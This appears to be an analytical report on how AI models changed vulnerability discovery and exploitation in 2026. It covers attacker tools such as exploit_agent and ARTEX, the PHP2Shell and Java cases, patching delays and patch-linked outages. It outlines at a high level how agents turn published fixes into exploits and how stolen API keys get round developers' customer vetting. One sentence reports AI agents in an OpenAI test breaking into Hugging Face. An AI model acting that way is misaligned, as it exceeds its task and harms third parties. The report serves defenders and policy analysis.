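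That advantage for closed models may not last. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. Both forecasts depend on open-weight developers matching the 2026 jumps in capability as quickly as they matched earlier, smaller ones. AISI cautions that its measurements cannot predict whether they will.

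Open-weight models are also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, one full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts would help if the model failed at random, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time.

Some critics of Anthropic's announcement claimed that small models, cheap enough to run almost anywhere, can find the same flaws as Mythos Preview. They based this on tests in which a small model was given the faulty passage of code and asked what was wrong with it. The objection to these tests is that choosing the passage was the hardest part of finding the flaw, as it would have been with Heartbleed.

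False alarms make the search harder still. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program consists of 10,000 blocks of code, 5 of which contain a serious flaw. A small model recognises 90% of flawed blocks but also wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Run on the whole program, it would report four or five real flaws and about 1,000 false alarms, so someone would have to check more than 200 reports, on average, to find each real flaw. The same model would score about 90% on a test that used only flawed blocks, because such a test can't measure false alarms.

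The objection is weaker for flaws that a machine can check. If a tool can automatically confirm that an input makes the program misuse its memory, an attacker can discard a thousand false alarms from a small model with almost no effort. Mythos Preview did not read every file with equal care either, since Carlini and colleagues had it rank the files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Small models with good automatic checks could therefore become useful for finding some kinds of flaw. But an attacker must still exploit the flaw, and the weaker models failed at this on ExploitBench even though the testers had given them both the flaw and its fix.

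### What would settle the size of the uplift

A convincing trial would randomly assign people to work with or without a current model. Participants would include working specialists and novices with some technical background, all with access to the internet and the usual security tools. The researchers would also run the model alone on the same tasks with the same budget. If novices with the model did about as well as the model alone, tests of models working alone would fairly estimate what a novice with a model could achieve. If novices did worse because they could not set the model up properly, those tests would overstate the danger from novices. If specialists with the model beat both the model alone and unaided specialists, the tests would understate the danger from skilled groups.

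The tasks should use flaws that became public after the model's training ended, so that it could not have memorised the answers. The researchers could show participants the faulty code in half the tasks and give them only the program in the rest. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the model's benefit comes from finding flaws and how much from exploiting them, and would directly test the claim about small models. Some participants should use the public version of the model and others a version without safeguards, to measure how much the safeguards reduce that benefit.

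Such a trial would be expensive, but its size would be manageable. If 10% of novices could complete a task without the model and 30% could with it, researchers would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations could recruit 120 professional exploit writers, so a trial of specialists would work better if each person did several tasks, some with the model and some without, in random order, and researchers compared the hours they took. The specialists would also need weeks, because the hardest vulnerability research takes that long.

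## What attackers have done with AI so far

Early in 2026, investigators looking back on 2025 still described AI as a minor factor in real break-ins. In February, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, said it knew of no AI-aided attacks on French organisations, according to Journal de l'Économie's *Un seuil important a été dépassé*. In March, Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, wrote that it did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", according to the Hindustan Times. In the cases from the rest of 2026, attackers handed whole stages of a break-in to AI, though mostly to get in through the same weak points as before.

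### A system that turned fixes into attacks

On 16 November 2026, Google's threat analysts described a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The server held a program called exploit_agent, which directed several AI models, some running on the operator's own computers. The title of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the recent activity as crossing a "significant threshold".

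Whenever the maker of a popular web application released a security fix, an AI agent called exploit_agent compared the code before and after, looked for the flaw that the fix removed, wrote an exploit and launched it. No person approved the steps. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google had not previously seen attackers automate both the search and the attack "without a human in the loop". The targets were n-days, meaning flaws that already had a fix. The case is evidence that attackers can automate work that used to take specialists a long time, but not that they have AI that finds zero-days.

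The analysts saw the program, data stolen from victims, and scripts for use after a break-in, including one that removed back doors left by rival attackers. They inferred from traces of the victims that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. They did not say who ran the server or how many sites were broken into. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* adds that Google did not establish that an exploit from this program led to the stolen data. The operator could have got the data by guessing passwords, since the server also held a script for that.

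Comments in a settings file were in Russian, and one called the setup a pilot. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* cautions that the language is not reliable evidence of where the operator came from. According to Journal de l'Économie, another line told the operator to enter the access keys in the file instead of the chat. That sounds like a chatbot's advice, so a model may have written the file in whatever language the operator was using with it.

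Nobody has published exploit_agent's success rate, but there is reason to doubt that it was high. After the PHP fixes in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, most of them probably written with AI. Google also described attackers whose models produced made-up details and even made-up targets.

### ARTEX and other ready-made tools

Most attackers don't need to build a tool like exploit_agent, because they can download one. Three days before Google's report, the FBI warned about one such tool in *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). A user gives ARTEX a goal in ordinary language, and its AI agents carry out the attack, from studying the target to copying its data. The developer, who later said ARTEX was for authorised security testing, released it in July, and attackers were using it by August. The developer took it down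 on 8 October, but copies and a paid edition remain in circulation.

ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one. On the attackers' machines that researchers examined, the most common choice was DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and had no visible guardrails against such work. Much of the damage from ARTEX so far may therefore have come from these models, which are well short of the best available, and attackers with better ones could do more.

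The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once, and that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI does not say how many of the attackers were novices. Some clearly weren't, since Chinese espionage groups also used the tool.

The security firm Huntress found that an attack through ConnectWise, a cloud backup service, compromised at least 162 customers, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The FBI said the attack "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customers' systems, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that this figure counts attempts to sign in. The compromised customers are about 7% of that figure. A Chinese espionage group that the security firm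 CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used the AI hacking tool ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine, or about 4.5%. Both success rates are minimums, and although they are low, failed attempts take an attacker little extra work when software makes them.

South Korea has had some of the worst known losses. One attacker took the personal information of about 67,000 people from banks. In a separate case, police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, mostly carried out with a tool called ARTEX. Seven people would have struggled to attack that many organisations by hand within a few months, although nobody has published an estimate of what the group could do without the tool.

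Researchers also counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in early November. The count is a poor measure of crime because it includes an unknown number of legitimate testers. Business Standard reports that from late August to early October, Google followed an attacker who had adapted PentAGI, a similar tool, to look for flaws in organisations across Asia.

Some attackers steal access to stronger models. Mandiant investigated break-ins in which intruders ran up more than $100,000 in AI charges in a single day, and underground shops resell stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Amazon set up decoy systems that recorded agents searching for keys to commercial AI models and using stolen keys to pay for further searches. Amazon had only moderate confidence that the tool involved was ARTEX, and it could not verify what the agents achieved elsewhere. This kind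 of theft is a problem for any developer that relies on vetting its customers, because the thief uses an approved customer's key.

### Cases from earlier in 2026 and from 2025

On 8 September, Google reported that a suspected criminal had broken into an organisation's cloud servers and built a group of AI agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical problems by themselves, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). In late August, an attacker used the two flaws in printer-management software against hundreds of organisations. Investigators think the attacker probably used AI to build the exploit and pick targets, but their inference is weaker evidence than a server full of the attacker's own files.

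Harm can also start without a human attacker. In July, AI agents taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests broke into Hugging Face. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* describes the flaws they used as previously unknown.

In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) says the flaw allowed a bypass of the second login check in a popular tool for administering computers. The criminals planned to use it on many victims at once, but their own mistakes probably interfered. Google told the software's maker, which released a fix. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that finding the exploit "may have prevented" a wide-scale attack.

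A flaw of this type is useful to criminals who once needed only a password to break in, as at Colonial Pipeline. One failed attempt is weak evidence that these criminals are turning to exploits, but cases like it would appear at the start of such a shift.

The oldest of these cases is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 under the label GTG-1002. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI in Offensive Security*, calls it the first large-scale espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. This is a more modest claim than the one Google made a year later, because a person can still direct a campaign that AI coordinates. The case came to light through Anthropic because the attackers were using its product. A developer has no such chance to notice an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines.

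### Why a small share can hide a growing number

Individual cases cannot show how common such attacks are. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) addresses that question by counting flaws. Google saw attackers use 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. That was 141 flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Help Net Security reported. The table converts the totals to monthly averages. Its figure for flaws disclosed in 2025 comes from the CVE Program, and its n-day counts are all exploited flaws minus the zero-days.

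| Average per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | about 4,000 | about 7,600 | 1.9 times |
| Flaws exploited | 10.6 | 17.6 | 1.7 times |
| Zero-days exploited | 8 | 11 | 1.4 times |
| N-days exploited | about 3 | about 7 | 2 to 3 times |
| Flaws exploited that Google rates high-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 | 4 times |

The number of disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers used rose by two thirds, but their share of all disclosures fell slightly, from about 0.26% to 0.23%, because disclosures grew even faster. Cataloguing more flaws that nobody attacks does not make a hospital safer.

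Some of those extra entries reflect little added danger. ilsoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* notes that automated cataloguing can inflate the total, and that Google counted about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel without seeing attackers use any of them as a zero-day. The share for 2026 is also incomplete, because attackers had only weeks to exploit a flaw disclosed in August, and some will do so later.

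The figure in the high-risk row rose most. Google assigns the risk ratings, so if it raises a flaw's rating after attackers start using the flaw, part of that increase comes from the changed ratings. The increase still suggests that the growth is concentrated in the flaws that do the most damage.

ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) calls the rise in zero-days marginal, although going from 8 a month to 11 is an increase of more than a third. But the numbers are small, and Google warns that a single burst of attacks, or the timing of one maker's disclosures, can move them. August had 22 zero-days, and without it the monthly average for 2026 would be about 9, barely more than in 2025. If zero-days came to light independently at that rate, fewer than one month in a thousand would have 22 or more. However, they often come in clusters,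 because one attacker may combine several in one attack, so August could be a fluke or the start of a steeper rise.

According to Cisco Talos, new CVE entries grew by 105% and KEV additions by 37%, so the number of KEV additions per new CVE entry fell by about a third (1.37 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 0.67). The two lists don't cover the same flaws, however, because CISA can add a flaw to KEV years after its disclosure. Dontje also points out that attackers used only 3 of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September advisories. That share, about 0.3%, is close to Google's, but it covers one month and one company, and attackers had had about six weeks to use the flaws.

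AI played a working part in 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7's researchers tracked in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets and goals, and AI helped with tactics and carried out steps. The 8% is a share of reports, which can describe attacks of very different sizes. If 8 of 100 reports covered AI campaigns that each hit 200 organisations, and the other 92 covered ordinary attacks that each hit 10, the AI campaigns would account for 63% of the organisations hit. The Vapor Panda campaign had more than 200 targets, so the example isn't far-fetched, but nobody has published the numbers needed to do this calculation for real attacks.

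### What investigators cannot see

All these counts include only the attacks that somebody noticed, and nobody knows what share that is. If investigators caught one zero-day in four in both years, the actual monthly figures would be 32 and 44. If attackers got better at hiding and investigators caught only one in seven in 2026, the actual figure would have risen from 32 to 77. The counts can also overstate the growth in attacks, because defenders who use AI to search their own records may catch attacks they would once have missed.

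The known cases probably come from the less careful attackers. One operator left a server open, and ARTEX generates so much traffic that it can set off alarms. Google says current tools trade stealth for speed. A state service with a valuable target would more likely give up speed to stay hidden, and its zero-days might go uncounted for years. Outsiders would find only about 6% of them in a year at the low rediscovery rate in the RAND study.

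Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam suggested that zero-days have risen only modestly either because AI models are not yet good enough to find important ones or because states and brokers are finding many and keeping them secret. He considers secrecy less likely because so many legitimate researchers are also searching with AI. But Mythos Preview and Astra have both found zero-days in real software, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models lack the skill.

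Lack of access to the most capable models may do more to hold attackers back. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and the attackers who used ARTEX mostly ran cheap models. If access is the constraint, the number of exploited zero-days should rise when open-weight models catch up, which Haigh expects during 2027.

Investigators who notice an attack may not be able to tell that AI was involved. The evidence so far comes from exposed servers, AI companies' own records, decoys and patterns that models leave in code. An attacker who asks a chatbot to explain an error message, or tidies up code that a model wrote, may leave none of these. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. His claim and Rapid7's 8% could both be true, because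 he includes uses that no victim could detect. But he presents the claim as an assumption, and his employer sells security services.

### How the record bears on the three views

The evidence so far supports only part of the case for treating vulnerability research as a dangerous capability. Attackers have obtained capable models and are using AI to exploit flaws against many targets at once. The FBI lists energy and health care among the sectors that attackers have targeted with ARTEX, but as IBTimes UK notes, it names no hospital or government department with a confirmed breach. Public accounts of these cases describe stolen data and credentials, but no interruption of an essential service.

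An outage that began with an AI-developed exploit would strengthen the case for treating this skill as dangerous more than another doubling of the CVE catalogue would. Several months in a row with 20 or more zero-days would also strengthen it, especially if criminal gangs were using many of them. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. That puts them between mid-February and mid-May 2027. People will disagree about which attacks count as sophisticated.

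People who expect defenders to gain more from AI have to explain why attackers are exploiting more flaws each month. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when both sides increase their searching equally, attackers benefit before defenders do. That would explain a temporary rise, but not one that continues indefinitely. The relatively small rise in zero-days mildly supports the expectation that defenders will gain more, while the rise in n-days suggests that many machines are patched too late.

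Defenders' discoveries can also help attackers. An AI agent from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and six groups of attackers were exploiting it within a week of its disclosure. Google calls such cases an early indicator and not yet a trend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The best evidence for the defenders' side would be a fall in the number of publicly disclosed flaws (n-days) that attackers exploit, while researchers kept reporting flaws at the 2026 rate.

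The evidence so far best fits the view that attackers are not held back by a shortage of new flaws. Google says that the intrusions it describes still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, reached the same conclusion about the incidents it had observed. But this view was reassuring mainly because the work after a break-in takes skilled people and time, and AI tools now do some of that work. CERT-In found that they cut the time from break-in to damage "from days to a few hours". With such tools, the gang that could enter 500 companies but extort only 10 could extort more of them.

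The published counts don't track that change well because they count flaws or reports. A count of victims would track it better. If the number of victims rose while the number of exploited flaws stayed flat, attackers would be gaining mainly from working faster with the entry points they already had.

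## Whether flaws can be repaired before attackers use them

After a defender finds a flaw, attackers can still use it until somebody writes a fix and the people who run the software install it. AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than it has sped up writing and installing fixes.

### Why faster searching alone can help attackers

A calculation with invented figures shows why the wait matters. Suppose attackers find a given flaw at a rate of a per month and defenders at a rate of d. Once defenders have found it, a fix takes T months to reach a particular machine. The chance that attackers find the flaw while that machine is still open is

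P = 1 − [d / (a + d)] × e^(−aT)

The fraction d / (a + d) is the chance that defenders find the flaw first. The term e^(−aT) is the chance that attackers then fail to find it before the fix is installed.

| | a | d | T | Chance that attackers get there in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01 | 0.09 | 3 months | 13% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 months | 33% |
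| Installation is ten times faster too | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 days | 13% |

Defenders find the flaw first nine times out of ten in all three rows. The extra 20 percentage points in the second row come entirely from attackers who find the flaw after the defenders do but before it is fixed.

The formula assumes that both sides search at a steady rate, neither learns from the other, and attackers use a flaw as soon as they find it. It gives the risk over a flaw's whole life, and faster searching shortens that life. In the first row, ten months pass on average before anyone finds the flaw, compared with one month in the other two rows.

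The assumption that attackers learn nothing from defenders fails when the fix comes out, because attackers can study it. A more realistic version splits the wait into T₁ months of writing the fix in secret and T₂ months of installing it in public, when attackers work out the flaw at a higher rate b:

P = 1 − [d / (a + d)] × e^(−(aT₁ + bT₂))

This example uses the slow search rates from the first row, with two months to write a fix and one month to install it. If attackers need a month on average to turn a published fix into an exploit (b = 1), they have a 68% chance of succeeding in time. Installing the fix within three days reduces that chance to 20%. But if AI also cuts the attackers' average to three days (b = 10), the chance returns to 68% even with the faster installation. In November, Google caught an attacker automating the work of turning published fixes into exploits.

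### Two years and ten weeks to repair PHP

PHP runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its developers fixed two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. In the more serious one, if a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run commands on some servers without a password.

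The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the delay. A developer working for the foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed repair had a serious drawback. Some would have broken existing websites or given attackers a new way to crash servers, and others would have required changes to many add-ons written by outsiders. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

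The security company Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects find and fix flaws. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a working attack based on the 2024 problem, and OpenAI reported the same cause that day. The fix came out 71 days later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that, according to OpenAI, the fix took so long because it required major changes to PHP's engine.

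Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme, so their simultaneous reports are weak evidence of how quickly an outsider would have found the flaw. A third discovery, by another security company, Wiz, is better evidence. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* reports that Wiz started its own investigation on 19 August and sent PHP its findings on 24 August. If an attacker with similar tools had looked at the same part of PHP, ten weeks of secrecy would have been far too long.

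Tom's Hardware points out that one could also blame AI for the danger, since the flaw was effectively harmless while nobody could exploit it. Leaving old flaws alone would still be risky, because open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones and attackers could probably have done the same work before long.

### The last four days of the embargo

PHP planned to publish on 22 October. The secret started to come out earlier, in several ways that may have been unrelated.

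| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on a decoy machine run by Amazon |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers start to circulate online, without technical details |
| Later that day or overnight | Calif publishes a video of an attack by mistake |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon records the first of several new exploits |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a company that distributes software, publishes packages containing the fix |
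| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled time of PHP's release, which the developers had moved forward by a day |

Amazon thinks the first attempt came from an attacker, because it arrived through a commercial anonymity service. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* says Amazon does not know how this person learned of the flaws. They may have learned of them from a leak or discovered them independently. The attempt was on a decoy, so it does not prove that anyone broke into a real website before the fix, but Amazon advises organisations to check their records from 17 October onwards.

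Chainguard had received the fix early, along with other distributors, so that its customers could update as soon as the flaws became public. It published the fix about six hours before the scheduled time, which let attackers study it while almost everyone else was still waiting for it. The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of disregarding weeks of other people's work. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Chainguard did not respond to questions. Giving distributors a fix in advance speeds up installation but increases the risk of a leak.

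After the release, attacks multiplied within minutes. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. Its chief executive said it saw tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions.

Governments told people to act immediately. The US National Security Agency (NSA) advised taking unrepaired systems offline, and The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* reports that India's CERT-In issued a warning of critical severity. CISA called for immediate updates, and MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that CERT-EU advised organisations that could not install them to disconnect the affected applications from public networks. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, including the Australian cyber agency's site, which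 carried its advice on what to do.

### Why millions of attempts led to few known break-ins

Three weeks later, consultant Daniel Card had seen only a handful of confirmed break-ins and no sign of mass exploitation, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Most of the break-ins involved Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose owners had left the administration page open to the internet. In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) puts the number of compromised firewalls at 24.

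The attack was difficult to carry out outside a laboratory. Operating systems shuffle the layout of memory, and an attacker had to know the layout for the particular copy of PHP on the target. A wrong guess would usually crash the process. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar (*AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*) that the shuffling was partly why he had not yet seen a successful attack. He expected better exploits to follow.

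So fast patching only partly explains the low number of break-ins. If a flaw this widespread had been as easy to exploit as Heartbleed, the same release would probably have done much more harm. The known cases are also a minimum, because an attacker could read passwords and keys from a server's memory without taking it over. As with Heartbleed, installing the update does not undo such a theft.

Many servers may never get the official fix, which covers only PHP 8.2 and later. Estimates of how many are running older versions differ widely:

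- An analysis by VirusTotal, a Google service for studying malicious software, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them (15%) disclosed an unsupported version.
- Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might not receive a patch.
- Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* puts the share of installations on unsupported versions at nearly 73%.

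The first figure is a minimum, since many servers do not reveal their version. The last figure is probably too high as a measure of danger, because some Linux distributors write their own fixes for old versions of PHP. Even by the lowest estimate, the owners of hundreds of thousands of machines can't rely on the official update.

People who had updated PHP in October had to update again in November, when a new release repaired seven critical flaws that could let attackers run code. One of them existed because an October fix was incomplete, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* counts 18 catalogued flaws and more than 100 other bugs fixed in the update for the newest version. An incomplete fix is worse than the calculation above suggests, because attackers can learn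 from it where to search while the flaw is still partly open.

### Java: three hours to find and exploit, weeks to repair

On 17 November, Oracle repaired a flaw in Java, a programming language that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. Calif had found this one too. The flaw was in code that Java programs use to convert text back into binary data when they handle logins, file uploads and network traffic. On some processors, a faster version of that code miscalculated how much memory it needed.

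According to Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026), a researcher used OpenAI's coding agent to search the most complicated parts of Java for flaws. Most of its first findings were useless. The researcher had the flaw after about an hour and a first working exploit two hours later, for less than $200 in AI charges. Calif then took over six widely used business products without logging in, including Jira, which companies use to track work, and Jenkins, which programmers use to build and release software.

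Calif told Oracle about the flaw in October, according to Financial Express' *Oracle Java faces cyber attack risk*, so the fix took between 17 and 47 days. Even 17 days is more than 130 times the three hours that Calif needed to find and exploit the flaw. The gap does not mean that Oracle was slow, because it is easier to write an exploit that works once than a fix that works in every program that depends on the code.

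Oracle's release also didn't fix the versions of Java that Amazon, Microsoft, Red Hat and others distribute, so each of them has to publish its own update. Mynavi News' *Oracle Javaに11件の脆弱性、「Java4Shell」は認証不要でコード実行の恐れ* (2026) warns that many business applications contain a private copy of Java, which stays vulnerable after an administrator updates the main one. A company may therefore have to wait for Java's distributor and then for the application's maker before its own staff can install the fix. Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, expects unpatched systems to remain at risk for another five to ten years.

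Attackers may be slower this time. The flaw affects only machines with certain Intel and AMD processors, and each application needs its own exploit. Calif published code that demonstrates the memory error but withheld its attacks on particular products. JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for security incidents, knew of no real attacks by 18 November, but that was only a day after the fix came out.

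### The people who have to write the fixes

The first calculation kept T at three months when both sides searched faster. In practice, more discoveries can make T longer, because the same people have to handle them all. A team that can repair 20 flaws a month keeps up with 15 reports a month. If reports double to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a month and reaches 120 after a year, so a new report waits six months before anybody starts on it. With the faster search rates and a six-month wait, the chance that attackers find a flaw before it is repaired rises from 33% to 51%.

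PHP's security team is small enough for this to be a danger. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee, its director, and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Between 1 July and the middle of October, the security team published 15 CVE entries and worked through more than 100 other reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The team handled roughly one report a day, and about one in eight led to a published flaw. AI helps check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

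Worthless reports were already leading maintainers to change their rules before the newest models arrived. At the end of January 2026, the developers of curl, a tool that a huge number of devices use to transfer data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because they were receiving too many worthless reports written with AI. Ending the rewards removed one reason to send good reports as well as bad ones.

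Better models reduce the number of false reports, but a real report takes longer to deal with than a false one, because somebody has to write and test a fix. At the start of Project Glasswing, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's finds, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of them, though many makers had only just received a report or had not received one yet. Mozilla repaired its 271 flaws in one release, but few projects have as many security engineers as a browser maker. Even large companies had to hire. Hendrix and Faler note that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs Mythos had found.

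Microsoft's totals give the best idea of what arrives at the other end, on administrators' desks, but they need some care:

| Month in 2026 | Count | What the source counted |
|---|---|---|
| Before June | about 100 a month | Advisories |
| July | 622 | Flaws fixed in the regular monthly release |
| September | 975 | Advisories |
| October | 1,415 | Advisories |
| November | more than 1,000 | Flaws fixed |

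The rows are not one continuous series, because some count advisories, which are notices about flaws, and Microsoft publishes some of these outside its monthly release. But the three rows that count advisories all come from Dontje at Cisco Talos, and across them the count rises roughly fourteenfold by October. No reasonable difference in definitions could explain a rise that large. The extra work for any one company is smaller than the rise suggests, since nobody runs every Microsoft product and one update often repairs many flaws.

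Oracle's November update covered 655 flaws across its products. An administrator who uses both companies' software and runs PHP websites had to handle all of this in the same month.

### How much time administrators have

Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP that it used to take a month or two for someone to publish code demonstrating a flaw, and another month or two for criminals' ready-made tools to include it. He says in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that this now takes hours or days. He is describing the flaws that attackers choose to use. By his estimate these have historically been 5–6% of the total, and he sees no sign that the share is growing. (The estimates from CISA, VulnCheck and Google are all lower.)

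According to Rapid7 figures reported by Help Net Security, 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure. Organisations took a median of 43 days to repair KEV-listed flaws, about six times as long. If the chance of finishing a repair were the same every day, about 11% of organisations would finish within a week. The real share is probably higher for emergencies such as PHP2Shell, when staff set other work aside, and lower for obscure flaws. Even if organisations worked twice as fast, most would still be exposed when the typical attack begins.

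Part of the delay is deliberate. Daniel says that most businesses accepted no risk of breaking anything, so they tested each patch at length before installing it. He thinks they now have to weigh that risk against the risk of an attack. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of causing an outage that would cost $2 million, and a week of testing would reliably prevent it. The testing then saves $20,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $50 million, the testing is worthwhile only if the week's delay raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.04 percentage points. The added risk may well be lower than that for an internal system that no outsider can reach, but it is almost certainly higher for a public web server with a flaw that attackers are already using.

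Temporary protections can give owners some time to install a fix. OpenAI's partners, including Cloudflare, used the embargo to prepare defences for PHP sites before the flaws became public. A filter in front of a website can reject requests that look like a known attack, which partly protects the site before its owner installs anything. For the Java flaw, administrators can switch from the faster conversion code back to the slower version by changing one setting and restarting. This does not protect against the ten other flaws that Oracle fixed in Java on the same day.

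### Whether hurried patching caused the outages of November 2026

Fixes can also break the systems they are meant to protect. In mid-November, a series of outages in the United States led officials and journalists to suspect that fixes were breaking systems on a large scale. Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* and KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* list the dates and the causes each organisation named.

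| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Known link to security patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix, together with heavier traffic and reduced server capacity | Unclear |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Overload of an ageing communications system | None |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware | None |
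| 16 November | United Airlines | None given | None |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | Unclear |
| 17 November | Marriott | A "technical issue" | None |
| 17 November | NSA | Scheduled maintenance | A senior official blamed PHP patches |

The NSA outage is the only one that somebody in a position to know has linked to the PHP patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had not come back up as expected after the patching, and that this had happened at the NSA, according to HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*. The agency itself mentioned only routine maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, since installing patches is a normal part of maintenance, but the NSA has not published any technical details.

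A network change contributed to Microsoft's outage, but the company had begun introducing it in the summer, so a last-minute rush is an unlikely explanation. Microsoft did not immediately say what the change was for. Apple's update could have contained security fixes or new features. The FAA's failure halted departures across the country for about four hours, and the reported causes involve old equipment and routing.

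The broader claim rests on suspicion. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate's intelligence committee, said that organisations "appear" to be suffering from the pressure to install many fixes at once. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reported that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, "suspected" multiple patches were to blame for the NSA outage. Neither claimed to have seen the results of an investigation. Financial Express' *America’s week of cascading tech outages & blackout rumours* reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that the outages were related. He was mainly answering fears of a coordinated attack, and his statement doesn't rule out that several organisations separately made the same kind of mistake.

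Large organisations have outages all the time, so seven in six days could be a coincidence. After Microsoft's failure disrupted email around the world, journalists also had more reason to report smaller ones, such as a few hours of trouble with Marriott's sign-in page. To link the outages to the surge in security patches, investigators would have to find out which ones began with an update, whether staff had skipped their usual tests, and whether such failures were more common than in the months before the surge.

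The suspicion is still reasonable, because the risk of an outage grows with the number of updates. If each update has a 1% chance of causing an outage, an organisation that installs 50 has about a 40% chance of at least one. If hurrying doubles that 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one rises to 64%. Installing an update on a few machines first, and on the rest a day later, would prevent many of these failures without leaving most machines vulnerable for weeks.

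The October shutdowns are firmer evidence that discoveries can interrupt services without a successful attack. Operators took government, university and health service websites offline because they did not yet have the PHP fix or could not install it in time. Some of the sites were down for days. Few PHP attacks succeeded, so many of the sites would probably have been unharmed if they had stayed online, but nobody could have known that on 21 October.

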